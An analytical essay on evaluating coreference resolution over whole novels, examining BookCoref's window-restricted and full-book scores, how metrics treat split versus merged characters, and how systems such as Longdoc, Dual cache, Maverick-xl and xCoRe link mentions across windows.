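The paper's table almost certainly contains a misprint. It lists a window-restricted MUC of 80.8 for fine-tuned Longdoc, which would make the CoNLL F1 72.8, but the paper gives 76.2. Every other average in the table matches its components to within a quarter of a point. A MUC of 91.1 would produce 76.2, and it would be consistent with Longdoc's split-input MUC of 91.2 and with the other two fine-tuned systems. If the average is wrong instead, Longdoc's two differences would be 5.8 and 4.3 rather than 9.2 and 0.9. Longdoc would still have the smallest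 gap between full-book and window-restricted scores, but reading a whole novel would no longer appear to leave its local accuracy almost unchanged.

### From window-restricted to full-book scores

The full-book and window-restricted scores come from the same output, so the gap between them cannot come from the system behaving differently. The obvious interpretation is that the gap measures errors that occur only between windows. Under this interpretation, fine-tuned Dual cache loses 22.7 points because it fails to keep track of people from one window to the next, and Longdoc loses 9.2 for the same reason.

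That is roughly right, but mistakes inside windows also contribute to the gap. Suppose a novel has 50 windows and 25 characters, and each window features six of them with 20 mentions each. A program links everyone correctly from the first page to the last, with one small fault. In every window it leaves a "she" and a "her" in a chain of their own, when they belong with the other mentions of the same woman a line or two away. If these strays are spread evenly over the cast, the scores are:

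| | MUC | B³ | CEAF-φ4 | CoNLL F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Window-restricted | 99.6 | 98.5 | 91.5 | 96.5 |
| Full-book | 99.6 | 98.3 | 49.6 | 82.5 |

The gap between the per-window and whole-book scores is 14 points, although the program never lost a character between windows. Almost all of the gap comes from CEAF-φ4, which counts chains. Each window has seven chains instead of six, but the extra chains add up over the novel, which ends up with 75 instead of 25.

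B³ hardly changes in this example, so it is the better score for judging consistency across windows. Among the fine-tuned systems, the gap in B³ is 12.9 points for Longdoc, 17.5 for Maverick-xl and 25.5 for Dual cache. The systems rank in the same order as with CoNLL F1, and Dual cache still loses about twice as much as Longdoc.

MUC moves slightly the other way. The fine-tuned systems have a lower MUC within windows than over the whole book, even though the windowed test is easier, because MUC counts the pieces a chain is split into. If a program gives one of Ruth's 20 mentions in every window to her brother, her chain over the whole book is split into two pieces. Only one of its 999 links is missing, so recall is 99.9% despite the repeated mistake. Scored by window, one of 19 links is missing each time, and recall drops to 94.7%.

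The gap can also be small when a system makes a serious error across windows. Suppose Ruth and her brother, the two main characters of a novel, have ten mentions each in all 50 windows. A system puts both of them in a single chain when it reads the whole book, but keeps them apart when it reads one window at a time. The full-book CoNLL F1 is 70.4 and the window-restricted score is 69.5, a gap of only 0.9 points, because the two are wrongly joined within every window as well. Only the split-input score, which is 100, shows that the error arises when the system reads the book as a whole.

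A large gap between full-book and window-restricted scores is good evidence of errors across windows, at least when the gap also appears in B³, but a small gap doesn't show that a system is consistent.

### What reading the whole book costs

Subtracting the window-restricted score from the split-input score shows how much worse a system handles the same 1,500 tokens when it has also read the rest of the novel. For fine-tuned Longdoc the difference is 0.9 points, so it groups the mentions in a window about equally well whether it reads four pages or all of *Pride and Prejudice*.

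Maverick-xl scores 8.8 points lower in the window-restricted setting than in the split-input setting after fine-tuning, and 12.2 points lower before it. When the system reads the whole book, a pronoun that had perhaps a hundred earlier mentions to choose from in a single window has thousands. Fine-tuning did not prepare the system for that choice, because it used only windows of 1,500 tokens, the same length as in the split-input test. After fine-tuning, MUC drops by just one point between the two settings, while B³ drops by 9.4 and CEAF-φ4 by 16.3. Merging Ruth and her brother produced a similar pattern, with MUC nearly unchanged and the other two scores much lower. Some of the 8.8-point drop may therefore come from characters that Maverick-xl merged or split over long distances, which would be a loss of consistency rather than of local skill. The paper reports only F1 values, which are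 not enough to confirm this.

Counting singletons could also make the accuracy lost by processing the whole book look smaller than it is. When a system has read the whole novel, a character's only mention in a window already belongs to a longer chain, so it remains as a singleton after the chains are cut into windows. A system that reads only the window has to mark a phrase that it cannot link to anything.

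BookNLP is the exception, scoring 2.4 points higher within windows after reading the whole book, so the paper's statement that all systems do better on shorter inputs is not quite true. BookNLP has a separate component that groups characters, and a whole novel may give it more names to use, though Martinelli and colleagues don't investigate this. In principle the extra text can help any system, since a window sometimes lacks the information needed to link two of its mentions. The drop in the other systems' scores after reading the whole book is therefore what remains after any such help.

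### The two explanations in the paper

Martinelli and colleagues draw two conclusions from these numbers. The first is that traditional coreference scores are biased against full books, because every system scored higher when they evaluated the same output window by window.

But Ruth's 50 chains also scored far higher by window, only because the program had lost track of her, so we can't answer the question from the gap alone. That would require testing output that is known to be consistent across a book but contains ordinary local mistakes, like the invented novel with the stray pronouns. The size of the gap on that output would show how much the scores themselves contribute to it. The paper doesn't include such a test.

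The automatic pipeline that produced the training labels provides some evidence that a book's length does not force scores down. It got a full-book CoNLL F1 of 80.5 on the same three novels. Its CEAF-φ4 was 77.5, compared with 45.3 for fine-tuned Longdoc. Unlike the other systems, the pipeline starts from a list of the characters' names and uses it to connect the windows, so it cannot keep adding new versions of the same character. Still, its results show that a consistent program can score about as well on a whole novel as good systems do on short texts.

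In the follow-up work on xCoRe, Martinelli and colleagues gave their new system perfect chains inside each window, so it only had to join them. Its full-book score rose from 62.9 to 78.4. The 15.5-point gain shows that local mistakes account for a good part of a low full-book score. The remaining 21.6 points were lost by joining windows badly, though the number of points lost for each bad join depends on the scoring method. These windows could be up to 4,000 tokens long, so the figures aren't exactly comparable with those from the BookCoref settings.

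The complaint about bias is therefore fair for CEAF-φ4, because small local errors accumulate in it over a long book. It is much weaker for B³, which still fell by 12.9 to 25.5 points in the fine-tuned systems.

The evidence is better for their second conclusion, that Dual cache is accurate locally but inconsistent over a whole book, because it comes from comparing two systems. After fine-tuning, Dual cache scores one point below Longdoc within windows (75.2 against 76.2) and 14.5 points below it on full books (52.5 against 67.0). Martinelli and colleagues scored both systems on the same novels in the same way, so a general bias against long texts should have affected both. CEAF-φ4 could still exaggerate the difference if Dual cache leaves more stray chains, but B³ also shows a larger gap on full books (48.0 against 62.4) than within windows (73.5 against 75.3).

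The exact size of the gap is less certain. The xCoRe paper repeats the BookCoref scores for Longdoc and Maverick but reports 58.9 instead of 52.5 for Dual cache. If Dual cache's window-restricted score stayed at 75.2, its gap would shrink from 22.7 points to 16.3. That would still be the largest gap among the fine-tuned systems, but since two papers from the same group differ by six points on this score, small differences elsewhere in the table may not be reliable.

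"Locally accurate" is also relative. Dual cache's 75.2 within windows is seven points below what Maverick-xl achieved when it read the windows separately.

### What three novels and 2,000 words can support

The annotators' MUC agreement of 96.1 was measured on a 2,000-word sample, about 1% of the text they annotated and not much more than one window. Agreement was 95.5 for LitBank and 83.0 for OntoNotes, and Martinelli and colleagues acknowledge that annotating only characters helped raise their score.

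This supports the reference labels used for the window-restricted and split-input scores, because those labels only concern who is who within a few pages. It is very weak evidence for the whole-book labels. If an annotator consistently assigned a character's mentions in chapter 40 to the wrong person, a perfect system's full-book scores would fall, but its window-restricted scores would not. It would then look as if the system had been inconsistent. The character lists make such errors less likely, but nobody has checked how often they happen.

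The annotations contain small errors. The user AntoineBourgois reported in *Incorrect mention span annotation in BookCoref* that one mention in *Animal Farm* marks a comma instead of the "he" next to it. One misplaced mention among 23,500 makes no visible difference to any score.

Having only three books is a bigger limitation. *Pride and Prejudice* is by far the longest and has most of the mentions, so it dominates the totals, and it was also the hardest novel for all three fine-tuned systems. Martinelli and colleagues chose it partly because its many characters and pronouns are known to mislead coreference programs. Dual cache scored 47.9 on it and 68.9 on *Siddhartha*, where it beat Maverick-xl. The paper does not break down the window-restricted scores by novel, so the gap of 22.7 points could mostly reflect one book with many characters. Every fine-tuned system also did worse on *Animal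 Farm*, the shortest of the three, than on *Siddhartha*, so length alone doesn't explain the results.

All three novels are also famous, so a model may have seen the characters in training, either in the novels themselves or in study guides. Martinelli and colleagues suspect that the language model that checks character labels in their own pipeline may sometimes answer from memory rather than from the passage it is given. They recommend testing on less well-known novels.

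## Telling split characters from merged characters

A gap between window and book scores shows that a system loses track of characters over a novel, but not how. Anyone who uses the output needs to know whether the system divided Ruth Calder into several people or put her and her brother into one chain.

### Counting the characters

The simplest check is to count the chains. BookCoref's hand-made reference has about 22 chains per novel. In the xCoRe paper, Martinelli and colleagues report that xCoRe outputs 45 on average and Longdoc 14. They read samples of both outputs and concluded that xCoRe sometimes breaks long chains apart, while Longdoc sometimes puts different characters into one chain. They had to read samples because the counts alone have other explanations. A system that ignores minor characters also produces too few chains, and one that tracks a servant who isn't on the character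 list produces too many.

Longdoc has a higher full-book CoNLL F1 than xCoRe, 67.0 against 63.0, although xCoRe did better within windows in the samples Martinelli and colleagues read. They take this as evidence that splits lower the score more than merges. Splits don't always lower it more, since cutting one chain in half and merging two equal chains both give 70.4. Here, the chain counts may explain much of the difference. The three novels have 67 reference chains in total and xCoRe outputs about 135, so its CEAF-φ4 could not exceed 66 even if 67 of its chains were perfect. Longdoc outputs about 42 chains, which allows a maximum of 77. The difference between these maximums amounts to 3.6 points of CoNLL F1, close to the whole 4-point gap between the systems. This is only suggestive, because Longdoc's actual CEAF-φ4 is 45.3, far below its maximum.

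Whether Longdoc should have the higher rank depends on what the reader needs. Someone who wants Ruth's full history is better off with a merge than with a split. If her chain also contains her brother's mentions, the reader has to discard his, but everything about her is still there. If her mentions are split between two chains, a search of one chain misses part of her history.

Someone who wants no false facts about Ruth is better off with the split output, even though the merged output has the higher CoNLL score, because every mention in each piece of the split refers to her.

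Splits are also easier to repair by hand, since an editor can match the pieces by name. Separating two people merged into one of Longdoc's chains means checking hundreds of pronouns, because with 7,844 mentions per novel, its 14 chains could average up to 560 mentions each. If a person will check the output anyway, xCoRe's errors probably take less work to fix.

A character count can also be right when the output is badly wrong, because splits add chains while merges and omissions remove them. In *Serialization and the Character-System*, Barré, Bourgois and Poibeau (2026) ran a French coreference pipeline on three complete novels that people had already annotated. Besides counting characters, they measured how many of the top twenty characters' mentions went to the top three.

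| Novel | Characters in reference | Characters in output | Top-three share in reference | Top-three share in output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Manon Lescaut* | 61 | 106 | 71.6% | 70.1% |
| *Indiana* | 81 | 77 | 75.6% | 57.6% |
| *Dans les ruines* | 59 | 190 | 48.6% | 50.4% |

The pipeline found almost the right number of characters in *Indiana*, even though it split the protagonist into several people. In *Dans les ruines* it found more than three times as many characters as the annotators did, but the extra ones were mostly minor and the top-three share hardly changed. The character count and the top-three share together are much more informative than the count alone, but neither would change if a program swapped Ruth and her brother halfway through the book.

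Barré and colleagues then extended the check to twelve novels, averaging about 107,000 tokens. For nine of them, they listed only the main characters and expressions that could refer to nobody else, then compared the pipeline's chains with those lists. Precision falls when one chain contains the names of two characters, and recall falls when one character's names are spread over several chains. Precision averaged 95.2 and recall 83.6, and precision was higher than recall in every novel, so this pipeline splits characters more often than it merges them. Such lists take far less work than annotating a whole novel, but they leave out pronouns, which make up most mentions.

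### Giving the system perfect answers

Counts from the final output don't show which step went wrong. xCoRe finds the mentions in each window, groups them into chains within the window, and then joins chains from different windows. To find the step that fails, Martinelli and colleagues replaced the output of some steps with the reference answers. Besides the run with perfect window chains, they ran xCoRe with only the mentions perfect, and they repeated both runs on other texts. The scores are CoNLL F1.

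| Test text | xCoRe alone | Correct mentions | Correct mentions and window chains | Lost in joining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitBank excerpts, cut in four | 77.1 | 85.6 | 92.3 | 7.7 |
| BookCoref | 62.9 | 64.0 | 78.4 | 21.6 |
| *Animal Farm*, after training on LitBank | 42.2 | 58.9 | 62.7 | 37.3 |

On BookCoref, giving a system the correct mentions raises its score by only 1.1 points. Martinelli and colleagues attribute this small gain to the corpus marking only characters, which are easy to find. The 16.7-point gain on *Animal Farm* supports their explanation, because a system trained on LitBank also marks places and vehicles, and using the correct mentions removes these.

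They also conclude that correct window chains help little once a text is divided, and that joining is the bottleneck. The first conclusion is fair for the other divided texts they tested, where correct chains raised the score by 3.6 to 6.7 points. On BookCoref the gain was 14.4 points, two-thirds of the loss from joining.

The gap between 21.6 and 7.7 exaggerates how much worse xCoRe is at joining chains in a novel. A BookCoref novel fills about 19 windows of 4,000 tokens on average, while each LitBank excerpt was split into four parts, so a character's chain has many more places to break in the novel.

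xCoRe scored 78.2 on uncut LitBank excerpts and 77.1 on the same excerpts cut into four parts. That difference is only 1.1, so cutting up the text does not explain the 7.7 points either. Most of the 7.7 points presumably come from distant links that the system would also get wrong in the uncut text.

Martinelli and colleagues did not try the reverse experiment, joining xCoRe's own window chains perfectly, which would show how much a better joining step could achieve alone. In ordinary use, the joining step receives faulty chains, and if a chain already mixes two people, no way of joining it is right. The experiment they did run also can't separate splits from merges, because either could account for the 21.6 points, and the paper gives a chain count only for the ordinary run.

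### Sorting links by distance and by type

For each mention, Bourgois and Poibeau's pipeline either picks an earlier mention as the antecedent or starts a new chain. It considers up to 30 earlier mentions for a pronoun and up to 300 for a name or noun phrase. When they ran it on 31 French texts with the correct mentions supplied, it chose wrongly for 8,496 of the 71,105 mentions.

For 1,478 of these, the right antecedent was too far back for the program to consider. The program started a new chain for about half of them and linked the other half to an unrelated character. For the other 7,018, the right antecedent was within range, but the program picked a different one nearly 90% of the time. In total, it made roughly 7,000 wrong links and failed to make about 1,450.

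That suggests the program mostly merges characters, but Barré and colleagues found mostly splits with a version of the same pipeline. A single wrong link can cause both errors. If the program puts "Miss Calder" in chapter 30 into another woman's chain, the pronouns that follow go with it, which splits off part of Ruth's chain and merges it into the other woman's. Many wrong links probably involve only a stray pronoun or two, which a test based on names would miss.

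It would help to know at what distance links fail, but scoring by distance has proved awkward. Novák and colleagues tried to design a score for only long-range entities but gave up because a predicted entity slightly shorter than the threshold would have counted as completely missing, which they considered too harsh. They ordered whole documents by entity range instead.

Scoring pairs of mentions would avoid the problem, because the distance between two mentions does not depend on which chains a system puts them in. A program that breaks Ruth's chain at every window boundary finds every pair within a window, misses every pair that crosses a boundary, and adds no false pairs. A program that merges her with her brother finds every pair at every distance but adds false ones. Splits would therefore show up in recall at each distance, and merges in precision.

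Tong and Wang (2025), in *NovelCR*, built a dataset around longer links. Its English part has 148,000 mentions, and they report that 85% of its pairs span three or more sentences. Three sentences still fit easily inside a window, so we can infer little from this figure about consistency over a book.

Scoring by entity type is more developed. *Interpretable Coreference Resolution Evaluation Using Explicit Semantics* (Gatti, Martinelli and Navigli, 2026) uses a separate program to label names and nouns with one of 29 categories, such as person, place or event. Each chain takes the category of most of its labelled mentions, so its pronouns get a category too. This covers nearly 90% of mentions. The paper computes two F1 scores for each type, one for finding mentions and one for linking them. For linking, it supplies the correct mentions.

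On OntoNotes, the link F1 was 0.89 for people and 0.68 for events, a difference that a single CoNLL score does not show. The breakdown also helped improve a system. A version trained on LitBank, which leaves out many categories, did poorly on other corpora. Adding three synthetic stories of about 2,000 words each, with every category annotated, raised its average CoNLL F1 on those corpora from 48.6 to 51.1. The same stories annotated under LitBank's narrower rules did not improve the score.

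All their tests used short texts. On BookCoref, where every reference chain represents a character, the categories would separate errors about houses and ships from errors about people, but they could not distinguish splits from merges among the errors about people.

### Testing the output in use

A researcher can also test whether the output is good enough for a particular job, without using coreference scores. Bourgois and Poibeau used their output to infer whether each mention refers to a man or a woman, which scholars need to know when they study how novels portray the sexes. They marked the gender of 804 characters by hand, based on what a reader knows at the end of the book. They left out singletons, plurals and characters of uncertain gender. The 804 characters account for 61,852 mentions in the 31 texts.

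The program first infers each mention's gender using rules based on explicit clues such as "he" or "Mrs", then looks up first names in a French database. Both methods are reliable but leave the gender of most mentions undetermined, partly because French possessives agree with the thing owned, not its owner. Finally, the program assigns the majority gender in each coreference chain to every mention in that chain.

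| Method | Male precision | Male recall | Female precision | Female recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 99.8 | 37.0 | 98.9 | 46.7 |
| Rules and first names | 99.8 | 38.4 | 98.8 | 47.4 |
| Rules, first names and coreference | 95.4 | 91.6 | 90.4 | 93.4 |

Coreference more than doubles recall for men, from 38.4% to 91.6%, and nearly doubles it for women, which is a success for a study of gender.

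A high gender score is only weak evidence that the program keeps track of characters. Suppose it splits the mentions of Ruth into 50 pieces, each containing a "she". Every mention comes out female, so the gender score is perfect, while the CoNLL F1 is 33.9. Merging Ruth with another woman doesn't lower the gender score either. A split lowers gender recall only if a piece contains no clue to gender, as might happen on a page of "I" and "you".

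Merging Ruth with her brother does cause gender errors, because whichever gender wins the vote, all the other sibling's mentions are wrong. Swapping the two halfway through the book would also put about half of their mentions under the wrong gender, without changing the chain counts. Female precision fell from 98.8% to 90.4%, meaning that nearly one in ten of the mentions the program labelled female belonged to a man, which suggests that such mixing does happen.

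A stricter test uses character networks, in which each character is a point and a line connects two characters who appear close together in the text. In *The Role of Natural Language Processing Tasks in Automatic Literary Character Network Construction*, Amalvy, Labatut and Dufour (2024) started from human annotations of 30 LitBank excerpts and gradually added random errors. Adding false links, which merges chains of mentions, sharply worsened everything they measured. Removing correct links, which splits chains, mainly damaged the lines between characters and left the set of characters fairly stable.

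This is the opposite of what Martinelli and colleagues concluded from the CoNLL scores. One reason is that the program of Amalvy and colleagues also matches names, so it can reunite "Emma" with "Emma Woodhouse" after a split, while a false link can cause it to group the wrong names. Amalvy and colleagues suggest a system that makes few but accurate links for anyone who only needs a list of characters. Their excerpts were only about 2,000 tokens long, and they acknowledge that real systems may not make errors at random.

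Some researchers avoid the problem by leaving out coreference. *GraphLit* (2026), a study of character networks, groups characters by name alone because coreference on full books is noisy and resource-intensive. Amalvy and colleagues found evidence for and against this choice. With perfect annotations, ignoring pronouns and descriptions left only 54% of the links between characters. But with a real coreference system, the F1 for identifying characters was 57.6, compared with 70.4 without one.

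Splits do more harm when measuring how far a novel centres on one person. To measure this in 12,011 French novels, Barré and colleagues scored each character's importance in the network with PageRank, a method first used to rank web pages. They then computed the Gini coefficient of those scores, which is 0 if all characters matter equally and approaches 1 if a single character dominates. Splitting a protagonist spreads that character's importance over several points in the network and lowers the coefficient. In *Indiana*, it fell from 0.617 to 0.537.

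That error is larger than the historical change they were looking for, a rise in the average from 0.407 in 1855–1875 to 0.451 in 1920–1940. Averaging over thousands of novels removes random errors but not a consistent bias, and the output was too low in all three annotated novels. They point out that a bias of constant size would not affect comparisons between periods.

The risk is greater for their finding that writers of newspaper serials spread attention over more characters, because extra splitting in serials would produce the same result. Disguises and double identities are common in serials, and coreference programs tend to split characters who have them. In *Le Mystère de la chambre jaune*, first published as a serial, the pipeline split the villain into three characters. They found no sign of extra splitting in the recall scores, which were 85.5 for the three serials among their twelve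 test novels and 82.9 for the other nine, but they consider twelve novels too few to rule it out.

Bourgois and Poibeau also proposed testing coreference on quotation attribution, the task of deciding who speaks each line of dialogue. Merging two characters would make it impossible to tell which of them was speaking, but splitting one character's chain would do little damage as long as each piece contained the character's name.

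## How systems link mentions across windows

Encoders process a novel in pieces, so a coreference system needs a record of the characters in earlier pieces and a rule for matching new mentions against it. Systems differ in both, and they lose track of characters in different ways.

The simplest approach keeps no record and lets consecutive windows overlap. A mention in the overlap belongs to a local chain in both windows, so it ties the two chains together. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Context Gaps*, use this idea to prepare long documents for question answering. They run Maverick on each window and count how often it puts two mentions in the same chain when a window contains both. For mentions that never share a window, they look for a third mention that shares windows with each, and multiply the two shares. Pairs that score above 0.9 go into one chain. (The multiplication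 never joins anything new, because a product above 0.9 needs two shares above 0.9, and those already connect the pair.)

The method therefore needs a chain of mentions in which each one shares a window with the next. When Ruth Calder leaves the ship in chapter 2 and isn't mentioned again until she returns in chapter 30, the method can't link her later mentions to the earlier ones.

### Longdoc keeps one vector per entity

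Longdoc, which Toshniwal, Wiseman and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Learning to Ignore*, stores a single vector (a list of numbers) for each entity. It works through the text from left to right:

1. An encoder reads the text in windows and gives each phrase a vector. A small network keeps the phrases most likely to be mentions, about three for every ten tokens of fiction.
2. For each of these phrases in turn, another network scores the match with every stored entity. Its inputs include the two vectors, the number of mentions the entity has, and the number of mentions since its last one.
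3. If the best score is above zero, the phrase joins that entity. The entity's vector becomes the average over all its mentions so far, which is (*n* × old vector + new mention) / (*n* + 1).
4. Otherwise the phrase starts a new entity, unless it looks too unlikely to be a mention, in which case Longdoc drops it.

When chapter 30 opens with "Ruth", Longdoc compares the name with Ruth's stored vector, much as it would have a page after her previous appearance. It also chooses among people rather than thousands of earlier phrases.

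In theory, the averaging makes early mistakes worse than late ones. Once Ruth's chain has 1,000 mentions, adding one more changes her vector by about 0.1%. But if it has only two and the system wrongly adds a mention of her brother, that mention makes up a third of her vector, and his later mentions become more likely to join her chain.

Longdoc also has no step that merges two stored entities. In *Great Expectations*, it would have stored the convict and the benefactor as two men long before the book reveals that they are one. The mention that reveals this can be added to only one of the two entities.

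A later version by Toshniwal, Xia and colleagues (2021), in *On Generalization in Coreference Resolution*, switches to the Longformer encoder, which reads up to 4,096 tokens at a time. They also trained it on three corpora together. The matching procedure stayed essentially the same.

The 2020 paper was mainly about limiting how many entities the system stores. The LitBank excerpt with the most entities has 199, but no excerpt has more than 18 active at once, counting an entity as active from its first mention to its last. So Toshniwal and colleagues gave the system a fixed number of slots and trained it to predict which entities had the fewest mentions still to come and delete them. With 20 slots it scored 75.1 on LitBank, against 76.5 with no limit. With five slots it scored 70.3, against 57.8 for a simpler rule that always deleted the least recently mentioned entity.

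Novels need more slots. The three French novels that Bourgois and Poibeau annotated average 159 chains, and their average entity range implies about 29 active characters at a typical point, not counting places or vehicles.

### Dual cache keeps two limited stores

The least-recently-mentioned rule fails on important characters who go unmentioned for a while. Guo and colleagues found that 6% of LitBank's entities accounted for 97% of the cases in which a mention referred to an entity no longer in memory. Most of these entities were mentioned often overall but had not appeared recently.

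Dual cache therefore splits the memory in two. One store holds recently mentioned entities and deletes the one that has gone longest without a mention. The other holds frequently mentioned entities and deletes the one with the fewest mentions. For each new mention, the system scores every entity in both stores, along with a placeholder for a new entity, and picks the option with the highest score.

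If the system links the mention to an existing entity, it blends the mention into that entity's vector, using a learned weight instead of Longdoc's plain average. If the entity now has more mentions than one in the frequency store, the system moves it to that store. Otherwise, the entity goes in the recency store.

Guo and colleagues define a cache miss as a case where the right entity is no longer in either store. A miss always causes an error, because the correct answer is not among the options. To count misses, they replaced the system's matching decisions with correct ones. With 50 slots on LitBank, the miss rate was 1.9% for a recency store alone and 0.69% for the two stores together. BookCoref novels average 7,844 mentions, so if the lower rate held, an average novel would have about 54 misses, each of which could split one character into two.

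They also compared coreference scores at different memory sizes. The table gives CoNLL F1, with Longdoc in the first two rows.

| Memory | LitBank | LongtoNotes | WikiCoref |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 78.6 | 77.8 | 63.5 |
| 50 most recent entities | 72.9 | 72.6 | 53.0 |
| Dual cache, 25 + 25 | 78.8 | 76.2 | 59.9 |
| Dual cache, 250 + 250 | 79.5 | 77.9 | 63.0 |

Two stores of 25 slots each recover most of the performance that a single store of 50 loses compared with unlimited memory. But on WikiCoref, a set of Wikipedia articles of up to 9,869 tokens, the two stores still score 3.6 points below unlimited memory, and it takes 500 slots to nearly close the gap.

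### Why Dual cache may lose characters that Longdoc keeps

On the BookCoref novels, Martinelli and colleagues ran Dual cache with 25 slots in each store and Longdoc with no limit. Dual cache nearly matched Longdoc inside windows but scored 14.5 points lower on whole books. The most likely reason is that Dual cache deletes characters from its stores and Longdoc doesn't, though the paper does not test this.

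The protagonist would stay in the frequency store, and whoever is in the current scene would stay in the recency store. A secondary character who disappears for ten chapters could be in neither, with too few mentions for the first and too long an absence for the second. When the character returns, Dual cache has to start a new entity or link the mention to the wrong person. If it starts a new entity, the links in the rest of the scene can still be correct, which would explain the high window scores.

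The annotated casts have 20 characters in *Animal Farm*, 9 in *Siddhartha* and 38 in *Pride and Prejudice*, so each cast would fit in 50 slots. Deletions can therefore only do damage if other entities fill the memory, such as people who are not on the character lists, or second copies of characters the system has already split. Each split would then use up another slot and make the next deletion more likely. Dual cache's CEAF-φ4 of 16.9, against Longdoc's 45.3, would be consistent with many extra chains, but the paper doesn't report the number of chains.

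The results for individual books offer some support. Dual cache trails Longdoc by 5.1 points on *Siddhartha*, 14.9 on *Animal Farm* and 16.0 on *Pride and Prejudice*. The gap grows with the size of the cast but not with the length of the book, since *Animal Farm* is the shortest of the three. Three books are too few to establish a pattern, though.

In one comparison, however, ten times the memory apparently made no difference. Martinelli and colleagues repeated the original *Animal Farm* test with a Dual cache trained only on LitBank and scored 36.8 with 25 + 25 slots, while Guo and colleagues had scored 36.3 with 250 + 250. At scores this low, other errors may have hidden an effect of memory size.

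The error counts in the 2020 paper support this explanation less than its text suggests. The text reports that errors shift from divided entities towards merged ones as memory grows, but the OntoNotes counts show both kinds rising. From five slots to no limit, merged entities rise from 706 to 853 and divided ones from 381 to 496, while missing entities fall from 1,116 to 603. A small memory in that system mostly caused omissions. But that system could ignore a mention when its memory was full, while Dual cache has to put every mention somewhere.

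The two systems were also trained differently. Martinelli and colleagues trained Longdoc from scratch on the automatically labelled novels, whereas Dual cache started from an existing Longdoc encoder and was trained on LitBank first. The paper doesn't report results on the same novels for Longdoc with a limit of 50 entities or Dual cache with a limit of 500, either of which would separate the effect of memory from the effect of training.

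There is little reason to limit memory when the only entities are characters. Fine-tuned Longdoc processed the three novels in 26 seconds using 5.8 gigabytes of graphics memory, while Dual cache took 473 seconds and used 11.8 gigabytes. Guo and colleagues had earlier found Dual cache faster on *Animal Farm*, where it took 375 seconds and Longdoc, limited to the 500 most recent entities, took 1,284. Martinelli and colleagues think that training on novels taught Longdoc to propose fewer and better mentions, so it has fewer to compare.

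### Maverick-xl compares mentions directly

Maverick predicts where each mention starts and then where it ends, considering only end positions within the same sentence. It then scores pairs of mentions and links each mention to its most likely antecedent, without keeping entity vectors. It uses a separate scorer for each of six types of pair, such as two compatible pronouns, a name and a pronoun, or two identical phrases.

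Maverick's encoder can in theory take 25,000 tokens, which is still far less than a novel. Martinelli and colleagues adapted Maverick for books as Maverick-xl, which encodes the text in separate windows of 4,000 tokens, the largest their graphics card could handle. It keeps the vectors of all mentions from every window, then links them across the whole book.

This approach has the advantage of never deleting or averaging anything. Ruth's name in chapter 30 can link directly to her name in chapter 2, and a mistake in between doesn't change either vector.

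Maverick-xl has many candidates to consider, about 31 million pairs of mentions in an average BookCoref novel. If Longdoc had tracked the cast perfectly, it would have only about 22 entities to choose from at the end of the book. In Maverick-xl, one high score for a wrong mention anywhere in the book is enough to put a "she", and every later mention that links to it, in another person's chain.

The mention vectors are also less informative across windows than within them. The encoder reads each window on its own, so the vector for "the captain" in chapter 30 reflects only the surrounding 4,000 tokens. If the book describes two captains in similar terms, little in the vectors distinguishes them.

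Like Longdoc, Maverick-xl cannot join two chains that already exist, because each mention links back to only one antecedent.

### Merging the chains from each window

Another approach resolves coreference within each window first, then matches the local chains that refer to the same person. A local chain gives more evidence than a single mention. If chapter 30 has a chain with "Mrs Voss", "Ruth", "the surgeon" and 57 pronouns, a system can compare all of these mentions with a chain from chapter 2.

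Gupta, Hatzel and Biemann, in *Coreference in Long Documents using Hierarchical Entity Merging*, link mentions across windows in rounds. They cut a document into equal parts, run an ordinary coreference model on each, and represent each chain by the average of its mentions' vectors. They then merge the parts in pairs, joining chains with the same kind of network that links mentions, so eight parts become four, then two, then one. Training the network to merge made it lose its ability to find mentions, so they keep separate weights for each job.

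The order of merging is awkward for a novel. With 64 parts there are six rounds, and parts 32 and 33 are merged only in the last one, although they are next to each other in the text. By then each chain's vector may be an average over half the book. Gupta and colleagues' system did better on a novel split into 64 parts than into 32, and they think averaging over longer stretches of text makes worse vectors.

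The system also discards any entity with a single mention in a part, so it would drop a steward mentioned once in each of 20 parts before any merging. Martinelli and colleagues blamed this flaw for the system's score of 42.8 on BookCoref.

Gupta and colleagues tested it on Theodor Fontane's *Effi Briest*, a German novel of more than 100,000 tokens. It scored a CoNLL F1 of 54.17, compared with 44.71 for an incremental system that works from left to right. The difference in LEA was much larger, 39.12 against 15.92, which they attribute to LEA's heavier penalty for splitting entities.

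The comparison behind those numbers may be unfair to the incremental system. According to the paper's description of the experiment, the German system was trained on a collection of novel excerpts, but the results section describes further training of its merging step on *Effi Briest*, the test novel. If the results section is correct, that training gave the German system an unfair advantage.

xCoRe, the system from the follow-up paper by Martinelli and colleagues, builds its window chains with Maverick's method and then merges everything in one pass. A small Transformer, the type of network that encoders are built from, then turns each chain into one vector. This replaces the plain average, so the network can learn which mentions matter most. Another network estimates the probability that two chains from different windows refer to the same entity. Each chain joins its most probable match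 if the probability is above 0.5, and otherwise it stays separate.

xCoRe compares chains regardless of the order of the windows, so chapter 30 can match chapter 2 as directly as chapter 29. It also never compares two chains from the same window, because the earlier step has already decided that they are different people. But the paper describes no rule that keeps them apart afterwards. If Ruth and her sister each have a chain in window 5, and both find their best match in the same badly formed chain in window 9, the sisters end up together.

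Both merging systems also train their merging step on correct chains made by annotators. In use, that step receives the local step's output, which can include chains that already mix two people.

### Cutting LitBank into pieces

To see how much the merging step contributes, Martinelli and colleagues cut the LitBank test excerpts into as many as 20 parts and compared the CoNLL F1 scores of three versions of xCoRe. The first lists the chains from every part without merging them. The second replaces the merging step with mention-by-mention linking over the whole excerpt, much as Maverick-xl does. The third is the full system.

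| Parts | No merging | Mention by mention | Merging whole chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 78.2 |
| 2 | 72.4 | 76.4 | 77.6 |
| 4 | 57.3 | 75.8 | 77.1 |
| 8 | 39.8 | 73.0 | 74.9 |
| 20 | 27.1 | 70.3 | 72.4 |

Without any merging, the score drops sharply. With merging, the system loses only 5.8 points even when each part is about 105 tokens long, roughly a paragraph. Merging whole chains scores higher than linking single mentions at every part size, but by only 1.2 to 2.1 points, so almost all of the recovery comes from linking across parts at all rather than from the choice of method. The result is similar on novels, where xCoRe scored 63.0 on BookCoref, two points above Maverick-xl.

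The experiment is still a poor stand-in for a book. Cutting a 2,000-token excerpt into 20 parts creates many boundaries, but no one is absent for long. The next part continues the same scene, usually with the same people.

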